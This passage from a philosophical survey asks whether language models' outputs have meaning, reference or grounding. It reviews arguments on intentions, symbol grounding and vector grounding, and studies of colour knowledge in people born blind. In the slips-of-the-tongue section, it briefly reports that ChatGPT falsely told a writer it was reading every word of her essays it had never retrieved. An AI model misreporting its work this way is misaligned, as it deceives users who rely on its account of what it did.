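Here v₁, v₂ and so on carry information from the tokens in the context, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on determine how much each contributes. Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, one for sports and one for animals, and "bat" started as (1, 1). After the words "The hitter swung the", attention might add (2, 0) and produce (3, 1). After "Out of the cave flew a", it might add (0, 2) and produce (1, 3). Real vectors have many more coordinates, which rarely have such clear meanings, but the same token still gets different vectors in different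 contexts.

Stone and Stojnić explain how training could separate the two senses of "racket". The network has to adjust the vectors in different directions to predict words like "serve" and "fault" near some occurrences and "din" and "banging" near others. They cite two studies of BERT, an earlier language model, as evidence that models do this.

BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, whereas the networks behind most chatbots use only the words before it. This partly defends Hattiangadi and Schoubye. If a chatbot began a conversation with "A bat is stuck in the window", its vector for "bat" could hardly indicate which kind of bat was meant. But a chatbot's words nearly always follow other text. In one of their own examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat can. Likewise, a message about a customer's credit score normally follows that customer's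 details, so the name "Muhammad" need not have the same vector there as in an article about boxing.

The claim that a model cannot separate the two senses therefore needs evidence, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not provide. To show that the model has an intention, researchers would need both separate vectors and evidence that the vector explains what the model writes. They could, for example, change the vector and check whether the model then writes about home runs instead of wings. A skeptic could still ask why the vector represents animals and not just words that often occur together.

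Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and conclude that such a network has no way of knowing that its vectors encode language. But the similarity is in the design before training, and a network trained on English ends up with very different weights from one trained on proteins. Nerve cells from the eyes and the ears also send similar electrical pulses, yet people can tell sights from sounds.

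Finally, they stress that a model's next token is partly random, while Sita chooses among words that express the same thought. But developers can turn the randomness off, so it cannot be what deprives a model's words of meaning.

### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

Text can have meaning even if the machine that produced it has no intentions. If a page from a biography blows into a broken photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether language models work the same way. On the view they call *bibliotechnism*, models pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

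The obvious difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by luck. A second program replaces the name in this sentence to give "Plato was born in 1564". The result is new and false, but it has meaning, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

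They argue that language models preserve a more general property, which they call *intelligibility*. A model trained on text people can understand produces more such text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A model's new sentences could therefore get their meaning from the text it was trained on.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy has meaning, because it preserves what the author meant. They deny that models preserve meaning in this way. In their view, readers give the text an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Readers can still learn true things this way.

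Lederman and Mahowald think a different problem for bibliotechnism is harder to solve. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model could not have copied the reference.

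Lederman and Mahowald find problems with tracing the reference to other people's intentions, whether those of the developers, the people who rated the model's answers, the user or the reader. If a frog evolved to croak only before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain", an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. So a sound doesn't have a linguistic meaning just because someone can learn something from it. The simplest explanation of the invented name would be that the model intended it to refer to Robespierre.

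Stone and Stojnić reply with a case in which a human friend plays the same game. The friend has Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers the history and gives a description of Marion Starlight that fits Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre, so the name's reference does not depend on what the friend intended. One could object that the friend has said false things about Barras, just as Luke said something false about Peano. But the cases differ because "Marion Starlight", unlike "Peano", had no earlier history as a name.

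### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić argue that even when people use words, the words don't need intentions to have meaning. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. We judge that this person has said something false, not that they have said nothing or that "rats" briefly meant cats. Similarly, a doctor might write "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but accidentally send it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

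Stone and Stojnić explain such cases using research on how people produce speech. A concept activates several related words in memory, and the speaker says the most active one, even if it is the wrong one. They argue that this selection determines which word the person has used, and that the word's meaning depends on the chain of uses leading back to its origin. For example, "racket" is two words, one for sports equipment, with roots in Arabic, and one for noise, from Middle English. They argue that a trained model also selects words that its training text connects to these histories.

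This account leads to the same conclusion about Sita that Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach, because she selected the word for the animal. Her case therefore does not show that intention matters rather than selection. In the slip of the tongue, where intention and selection differ, selection seems to be what matters.

Pronouns provide a further test of whether a speaker's intentions determine what words refer to. People find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They hear it as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If intentions determined this, the sentence should sound fine. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to, and that a chatbot's pronouns can follow the same rules.

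But the speakers in these examples know a language and normally mean what they say. A slip may have meaning only because the person who makes it is generally able to mean things. The examples show that a word can have meaning without an intention behind that particular use, but not that it could have meaning if the speaker never intended anything. To support the stronger claim, Stone and Stojnić rely on a comparison with a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

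They also argue that we need meaning to explain what chatbots get wrong. In 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it had not retrieved them. If its words had no meaning, it would not have said anything false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the text was false only on the ersatz meaning that Guinzburg gave it. That would explain how it misled her, but it is an awkward way to describe what seems to be a plain untruth.

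### From meaningful text to thought

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar" and draw no conclusion about whether chatbots have minds. The other arguments also reach different claims:

| Argument | Does the text have meaning? | Does the model refer? | Does the model think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Perhaps, since isolation is no obstacle | Left open | Left open |
| Chalmers on thinker/talkers | Assumed | Yes, if it is a thinker/talker | Assumed |
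| Butlin | Yes, if a chatbot has the right concepts | A chatbot could | A chatbot could have concepts |
| Cappelen and Dever (2021) | Yes | Yes, without needing attitudes | Not required |
| Ostertag | History alone does not show it | History alone does not show it | Not discussed |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | At most about tokens |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, though new names are a problem | Only if it has attitudes | Perhaps, if interpretationism is true |
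| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Not claimed | Not required |

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behavior well by supposing that it does. A good explanation makes accurate predictions across many situations and is easy to use. We gain nothing by supposing that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. But if we know what a friend wants and believes, we can often predict that she will buy coffee, which would be practically impossible to predict from the physics of her atoms. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, the success of language models at tasks such as word problems is evidence that they have these attitudes too. On this view, the models would not need to be conscious to have them.

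Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defending the view that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that *Going Whole Hog* does not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be. Externalism cannot supply this explanation, because the history of the name "Peano" can explain why a thought is about Peano and not Gödel only if the model has a thought at all.

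Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is also limited. Even if models' outputs are meaningless because nobody intended anything by them, this does not count against Chalmers' solitary arithmetician, which has no outputs. They separately claim that a network trained on text cannot acquire concepts of things in the world. That would count against such a network having thoughts about bats and boxers, but the claim depends on the technical premises that need evidence.

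## Arguments that meaning must be grounded in perception or action

A language model may not understand any of its words, even if it can borrow the reference of "Peano" from the people who wrote its training text. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. However many words you look up, you will find only more words you don't understand.

Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the *symbol grounding problem*. A classical computer program manipulates symbols according to their shapes. Harnad asked how the meanings of such symbols could be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols" (quoted in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, 2021).

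Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, a system forms *iconic* representations, which are analog versions of the patterns that objects leave on the eye and other sensory surfaces. It reduces these to *categorical* representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The system can then attach simple symbols to the categories and combine these symbols to express everything else. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from the description "striped horse" without having seen one.

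### A thousand words

Harnad accepts that most words don't need their own connection to the senses. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he says that a word has *direct* grounding for people who can recognize and handle the things it refers to, as most of us can with apples. Other words can have *indirect* grounding through definitions and descriptions, as long as enough words have direct grounding.

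Harnad and his colleagues studied how many words are enough. They looked for the smallest set of words from which one could define all the others in a dictionary. Here is a tiny dictionary, in which we take "not" for granted:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| Small | Not large |
| Large | Not small |
| Pony | Small horse |
| Horse | Large pony |
| Warhorse | Large horse |

Someone who understands none of these words can only follow the definitions from one unknown word to another, but someone who can recognize small things and horses can work out the other three. No single word is enough, though other pairs, such as "large" and "pony", would also work. Harnad reports that the smallest such set for a real dictionary has around 1000 words. He adds that people need not all start from the same set, and that they probably ground more words than the minimum.

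The figure shows how much we can learn from definitions once we understand a few words, but not that those few words must get their meaning from the senses. The circularity implies only that some words need a source of meaning besides definitions, and Chalmers accepts this in his two-tiered theory. In the tiny dictionary, we also had to understand "not", and nobody learns that word by recognizing and handling the things it refers to.

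Harnad regards mathematics and logic as purely syntactic parts of language, so he could say that Chalmers' arithmetician understands nothing. One can, like a pocket calculator, follow rules for manipulating their symbols without knowing what, if anything, the symbols mean. But this gives us no reason to believe that a being that does understand arithmetic must be able to recognize and handle objects.

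In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with GPT-4 published in 2025, Harnad still denies that language models understand. He contrasts the original Turing test, in which a machine has to converse in a way we can't tell from a human's, with a harder version. In that version, the machine also has to do what people do with their senses and bodies, and its words have to be connected to those abilities. Harnad admits that nobody understands how ChatGPT can do so much without direct grounding. He suspects that features of language help, such as a partial resemblance between the form of sentences and what they describe.

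Harnad also relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle could follow a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding any Chinese, so running the program isn't enough for understanding. Harnad thinks this argument fails against a robot, because seeing and grasping are more than computation and Searle could not become the robot by following its program. But the argument is about programs, so even if it works, it rules out only pure thinkers that think just by running a program. It doesn't rule out an angel, or a sealed brain whose thoughts depend on its biology.

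### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) describes two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing patterns. After a while it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

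The octopus can keep up small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It can still congratulate her, as B often did when she wrote about similar things. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here.

This would be a poor prediction about language models. The octopus learns only from two people's conversations, which may never have mentioned bears. A language model's training text includes wilderness guides and instructions for building catapults, and today's chatbots can write at length about both subjects.

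The octopus's failure would also be weak evidence about whether its words refer to anything. Someone who has always lived in a city may have no idea how to fight a bear with sticks, but still knows what "bear" means. Success would be weak evidence too, because if the octopus had overheard a third islander's advice about bears, it could repeat the advice and save A's life without knowing what a bear is.

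Bender and Koller also have an argument that doesn't depend on the bear example. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reports that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and consider it hopeless to reconstruct these intentions from the expressions alone. If they are right, nobody can learn a first language just from text.

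This conclusion is weaker than the sense-thought thesis. The octopus has eyes and arms, notices patterns and decides to impersonate B, so it can clearly think, and all it lacks is an understanding of English. Chalmers' arithmetician has no language to learn, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does, however, raise the question of whether pure thinker/talkers would understand the sentences they receive, as Chalmers simply supposes.

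### What people do with words

Lake and Murphy's *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2023) starts from the psychology of language. They argue that a person's knowledge of what words mean should enable that person to:

- describe a scene they perceive, and understand such a description
- choose words on the basis of desires, goals and beliefs
- respond appropriately to instructions and requests
- produce and understand new combinations of concepts
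- change their beliefs in response to what other people say

Lake and Murphy found that the models of the time judged word similarity well but fell short of these requirements. In a sentence Chalmers quotes, they concluded that word meaning in both people and AI systems "must be grounded in perception and action".

Only the requirement about scenes clearly involves the senses. A pure thinker/talker that wants to prove a theorem could ask for a hint, follow the instruction "Try assuming the opposite" and give up a belief when someone sends it a counterexample. The requirements describe well what people do with words. To conclude that AI systems must meet them too, we have to assume that anything with a narrower range of abilities means nothing at all. The requirements also count less against the many models that now describe images and carry out instructions, although Lake still defended the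 need for sensory grounding at the March 2023 debate.

Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun claimed in a 2022 essay, quoted by Chalmers, that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words" and that its common sense is "skin deep". Much of what we know, such as how a full cup behaves when someone bumps the table, is hard to put into words. A system that learns only from text may therefore miss a lot that children know.

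This doesn't require the sense-thought thesis, because shallow knowledge is still knowledge. LeCun made the same kind of complaint in October 2026 about the models' grasp of physical laws.

### Five kinds of grounding

"Grounding" has meant several things so far. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five:

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
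| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the look of a pitch or the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A representation and other linguistic representations | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | The ways in which two speakers use an expression | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | A medical program that looks up rules about symptoms |

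Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because other kinds of grounding rely on representations that already have meaning. If we connect the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog, and if we look the word up in a database, we have to explain what the database is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences we make with them.

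This is a strong objection to the idea that mental images explain meaning, but it is less clear whether it applies to Harnad. In his Skywritings post, he replies that the objection misses the point, since he was always concerned with the connection between words and the things they refer to. He thinks this connection requires being able to recognize and handle those things, not just having images of them. So both sides agree that reference is what matters, but disagree about what it requires.

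### How training could connect vectors to things

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world. These states must also have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information, as in Millikan's theory of content.

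Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-only models can easily meet the condition about information. People write about the world, so their texts carry information about it. Most of us likewise know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

The condition about function is harder to meet. A model can succeed at predicting the next token whatever the world is like. But later training on people's preferences rewards answers partly for accuracy. Suppose a chatbot sometimes says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and sometimes Canberra. If raters reward "Canberra", training strengthens the internal states that lead to this answer. These states survive because they carry correct information about Australia, so on this theory they acquire the function of carrying it.

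One could object that only the raters know about Australia, and that the model has just learned to please them. If most raters believed that the capital was Sydney, the same training would reinforce the wrong answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a process can select for accuracy without always achieving it, just as a teacher who makes some mistakes can still teach geography. This reply works best when the raters check the facts. If they reward whatever sounds convincing, it is doubtful that the training selects for accuracy at all.

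In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but thinks the problem is still unsolved. Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have meaning doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. On their view, an edge-detecting cell in the visual system represents edges even though it does something very simple.

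They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some areas. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers found directions in its internal states that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the encoded state of one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

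This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the game and uses this information to choose moves, but weaker evidence that it represents a *board*. The record of moves determines the position, and one could play the same game with numbers instead of pieces. So Othello-GPT may represent an abstract structure, which is what a pure thinker would be best at representing. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect ordinary text to provide this kind of training signal only in limited areas.

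*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) connects referential grounding to relational grounding. When people refer to things, they leave patterns in how words relate to one another, and training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. This could explain how a model gets information about the world from text, but Newman's problem remains for anyone who says that these relations alone determine what the model's states are about.

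### The same network without a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of learning as well as relations, as their version of the Swampman story shows. Suppose someone sets up an untrained network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained chatbot exactly. The two networks will respond in the same way to every question. But the untrained one has no history of learning, so Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that its states represent anything. They think even brief training would start to change this.

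Chalmers agrees with them that a thinker doesn't need senses, but he has to disagree here because he is an internalist about some content. If one network had thoughts about causes or numbers because of its internal organization, its duplicate would have those thoughts too.

Their exception for logical words makes their verdict on the accidental network less clear. If the meaning of "and" consists entirely in the inferences we make with it, and the network makes the same inferences, it is hard to see why its "and" should lack meaning. They would need to add that a pattern of inference counts only if the system has learned it. Chalmers would reject that addition, at least for structural concepts.

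Arithmetic is also a difficulty for causal theories of reference, as it is for Putnam's premise, because nobody has causal contact with the number two. These theories are designed for things like uranium and Australia, and they give us little reason to deny that a thinker without senses could do mathematics.

They also claim less than Chalmers does. They hold that a state can represent something even in a system that doesn't think or understand, such as the edge detector. So even if they are right about language models, it doesn't follow that the models have thoughts.

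### Cameras, robots and the internet

On this account, adding a camera or a body to a model doesn't automatically ground its states in the world. CLIP, a 2021 model, was trained only to match images with their captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of representing the things in the pictures. In the robot SayCan, a language model breaks a request into simple steps, and a separate system moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

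They therefore think that senses and a body are not sufficient for referential grounding. They also think that neither is necessary, because a model trained only on text can meet both of their conditions. Training that involves a body can still make a difference. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help a robot act in the world.

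Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, also separate grounding from having a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience. They say language models show that prediction doesn't need grounding, but they argue that the other three do. To pursue a goal, a system has to rank some states above others, and they think it can do this only if its symbols are connected to something outside themselves.

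This outside world can be digital. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It could sell code fixes, compare what each kind of work pays and adjust its plans. It would learn from feedback what effects its actions have, even though it has no body.

Ma and Narayanan's example makes a good case that intelligence doesn't require a body. Their imaginary agent receives input, so it has senses as Chalmers broadly defines them, but the example doesn't show that thought requires senses. Chalmers' arithmetician could also prefer a finished proof to an unfinished one, and this preference doesn't seem to depend on anything outside its own reasoning. Ma and Narayanan could reply that such a being isn't intelligent by their definition, but then their conclusion would leave open whether it thinks.

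### Does borrowed meaning count?

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé 2025) argues that language models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected the words in the training text to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and holding one another responsible for what they say. A model uses this work without repeating it. Floridi and colleagues say that the model learns that people *say* "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.

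They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or ask a model and interpret its output. If *h* is the person's situation, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A model's answer is sound if a well-informed person could conclude everything in it from reliable texts. If someone asks what plants need for photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound even though it leaves out water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because photosynthesis doesn't require soil.

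This is a useful way to define one kind of error, but it doesn't establish whether the model means anything. Their framework defines the step from the model's words to a claim about the world as the user's interpretation, so it assumes that the user supplies the meaning. A photocopier and a human expert could both produce sound answers by this standard.

The better argument contrasts learning about Paris with learning what people say about Paris. But a historian who learns from documents what people said about a battle can come to know who won. Floridi and colleagues can answer that the historian understands the documents because she has seen soldiers or fields, or at least other things. This reply repeats Harnad's demand for direct grounding and needs the same support. Floridi and colleagues also note that human concepts depend on sensory experience and social practice, but this doesn't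 show that every possible concept does.

### What critics can claim without the sense-thought thesis

If pure thinkers are possible, some things can have meaning for a being that has never sensed anything. Critics of language models would then have to give up the claim that all meaning requires sensing, but they usually make other claims too.

Defenders of grounding can still say that text-only models lack full sensory concepts. Chalmers accepts this about *red*, and Harnad's work on dictionaries suggests that the gap could extend to other concepts. Someone who understands "horse" poorly will also understand "pony" and "warhorse" poorly, because their definitions depend on it. If many of the thousand words in a minimal set, from which the rest of the dictionary can be defined, stand for things we see and touch, a being without senses might only partly understand much of the dictionary. It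 could still know many of the relations between these words, and its understanding of words like "not" and "seven" might be unaffected.

Critics can also say that human language gets much of its meaning from perception. This may well be true, and the words language models use would then get that meaning from people who could see and hear. But the sense-thought thesis is about what the *thinker* has been able to sense. A person who learns about uranium from a book depends on other people's observations, though the resulting thoughts are still that person's own.

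Finally, learning from text alone may be limited in practice. Ma and Narayanan think a system could in principle learn physical intuition from images and other data without a body, but they concede sensory experience in a body may be the only feasible way to acquire it. This claim about feasibility depends on what developers can build and what the models can learn, so a thought experiment about a mathematician can't refute it.

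## What people lacking a sense and text-trained models know about the sensory world

Experimenters cannot directly test whether a being without senses could think, because they have no such being to study. But they can measure how much language conveys about things we normally learn through the senses, and test whether a system with senses does better on tasks set entirely in words. The results bear on Browning and LeCun's claim that models trained on text have only shallow knowledge, and on Chalmers' view that a pure thinker/talker would know colors by their structure and through other people's words.

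### Are concepts made of sensory material?

Weak concept empiricism is the view that *some* concepts partly consist of sensory experiences or representations, which is widely accepted for the concept *red*. Strong concept empiricism is the view that *all* concepts do. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended the strong view about human concepts, including mathematical ones.

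According to theories like Barsalou's, we think about dogs by *simulating* them, which means the brain partly re-enacts the states it was in when we saw, heard or stroked a dog. Psychologists call a representation *modal* if it belongs to a particular sense, as a visual image does, and *amodal* if it doesn't. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* explains that, according to amodal theories, the mind converts sensory input into a purely symbolic format.

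Abstract words are a problem for the strong view, because it is unclear what we would simulate when we think about chance. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* discusses the reply that we understand abstract things through metaphors. We say that Christmas is approaching, for instance, so perhaps we think about time using our grasp of space. Trott finds this promising for time but doesn't see how it would work for words like "fun" and "chance".

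There is good evidence that simulation happens. Reading about actions activates parts of the brain that control movement, and reading about colors activates visual areas. But *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that much of this evidence is correlational. The simulation might be necessary for understanding, might only help, or might contribute nothing. Similarly, some people move their lips when they read silently, but reading doesn't require it.

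Chalmers cites the philosopher Edouard Machery's critique of the methods behind concept empiricism. One problem is that people can use mental images to answer a question even if their concepts aren't made of images. If someone asks you how many windows your home has, you will probably picture the rooms and count, but your concept of a window need not be a picture.

According to the recent reviews Chalmers relies on, human thinking uses both modal and amodal representations, and the evidence strongly favors amodal ones in mathematics. He adds that even Barsalou accepts that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

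People with *aphantasia* cannot voluntarily form mental images but understand language, which counts against Aristotle's claim that the soul never thinks without an image. However, Trott points out that there has been little research on whether their brains still simulate what they read about. They can also see and hear, so they are not examples of thinking without senses.

### What people born blind know about appearance

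Helen Keller was not born blind, so she is not a good test case even for knowledge of color. Researchers instead look for people who have had at most minimal light perception since birth and whose blindness comes from damage to the eyes or optic nerve rather than the brain.

John Locke doubted that a blind person could understand color. He thought that one who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to refer to their texture. But in 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that only physical things have colors and that people can perceive colors only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden and that milk was white. According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, blind adults also know how colors relate to one another, such as that red is closer to orange than to green.

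Most of the studies below measure agreement with a *rank correlation*. If two people put *n* things in order, and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each thing, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one person orders four animals by size as elephant, cow, dog, mouse, and another swaps the cow and the dog. The cow and the dog each differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ is 1 when the orders are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated.

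Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people, along with 35 sighted people online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or color. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated how many people in each group had put both in the same pile. They then compared these figures between the blind group and the sighted group. They also scored how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles:

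| Feature | Ease of description (higher is easier) | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Color | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' color. Color is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have agreed about it most if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is.

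The mistakes support this explanation. About a third of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, 65 percent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 percent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference works less well for color, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but otherwise have little in common.

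Kim and colleagues cannot fully exclude another explanation, which goes back to Locke. Blind people know shapes by touch, so when someone tells them a thing is round, they can connect the word to something they have felt, but they have nothing similar for "white".

Other studies also suggest that touch matters. In *Nonvisual and visual object shape representations in occipitotemporal cortex*, Peelen, He and colleagues (2014) asked blind and sighted people to compare the shapes of 33 familiar objects. The two groups gave very similar answers, but people can learn the shape of such objects by holding them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects that people can't handle, but about as often for objects that people can handle. Knowledge of shape is therefore poor evidence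 about what someone can learn from words alone. Color is a better test because it has no close counterpart in touch or hearing.

### Knowing why bananas are yellow

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common color for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But the two groups agreed about which kinds of things share a color. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought this less likely for two books.

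The researchers also described unfamiliar objects from a remote island, such as green "Enly" gems that the islanders used for power. Participants guessed how likely another object of each kind was to be the same color. Neither group had seen or heard of the objects before, but their answers were again similar. This is good evidence that blind people understand general principles about color and haven't just memorized facts.

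Blind people can reason well even when their answer is wrong. Trott reports that some blind participants thought polar bears were black and explained that the color helps the bears absorb heat. Polar bears have white fur, but the skin under it is black.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects formed pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colors helped only one object serve its purpose.

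The average correlation with a reference group of sighted people was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. Both groups gave more colors to objects that would benefit from having many colors. When asked about a fairy tale book, one blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colors get a child's attention, while a sighted participant remembered the books at home.

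These findings fit Chalmers' view that one can learn a lot about color through structure and other people's words, but such a learner may also miss a lot. Blind people disagreed with sighted people about many animal colors, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to sort them.

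Language can also carry associations that seem to have no practical use. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

Still, every participant could hear and touch. They learned the word "yellow" from people they could interact with, and many of their general ideas about animals and artifacts may come from handling things. A blind person's understanding of color shows that one can understand something without the sense normally used to perceive it, but it doesn't show that one can do so without any senses.

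### Two kinds of color knowledge in the brain

Brain imaging can test whether knowledge of color always relies on the visual system. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared people blind from birth or early life with sighted people. According to the summary in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023), a region toward the back of the brain represents object colors only in sighted people, in a way that depends on having seen them. A second region, near the front of the temporal lobe, represents object colors in both groups.

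The second region is connected to the language system, so it probably stores what people have learned through language. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* calls this and similar results "compelling evidence" that people have non-sensory knowledge as well as knowledge derived from the senses.

People born blind also seem to treat words for visible things differently from ordinary abstract words. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) recorded their brain activity for words like "rainbow" and "red" in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, the response to "rainbow" differed from the responses to "freedom" and to "rain", which blind people can hear and feel.

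Even in people who can see, knowledge of color may partly depend on language. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 33 stroke patients gray pictures of fruits and vegetables and asked whether each was normally red. All the patients could match the word "red" to a red patch. But those with more damage to the connection between a visual region and a language region had weaker patterns of color knowledge in the visual region and did worse on tests of object colors.

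These results are hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge of color must come from seeing it. But a strong concept empiricist can reply that a blind person's knowledge of red consists of other sensory material, such as memories of warm things and of sentences they have heard. Finding this knowledge near a language region of the brain doesn't refute that reply, because people perceive language through the senses too.

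The location of brain activity is also an uncertain guide to what it represents. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally processes sight also responds to language. So activity there doesn't necessarily mean the person is having anything like a visual image.

### Early results from language models

Unlike a blind person, a model trained only on text has no touch or hearing. In his 2023 address, Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues, including a 2021 paper by Mostafa Abdou and others and a 2022 paper by Roma Patel and Pavlick. He says that models trained on text about colors or spatial directions arrange them in nearly the same way as models that also learn from images. For example, orange lies between red and yellow in both. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes the 2021 result more cautiously,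 as recovering *aspects* of the structure of perceived color from text.

This is evidence that text contains information about how colors are related. But the people who wrote the text could see, and a model can reproduce the pattern in their writing without having their concept of red. As with Søgaard's results, a match in structure doesn't establish a match in content.

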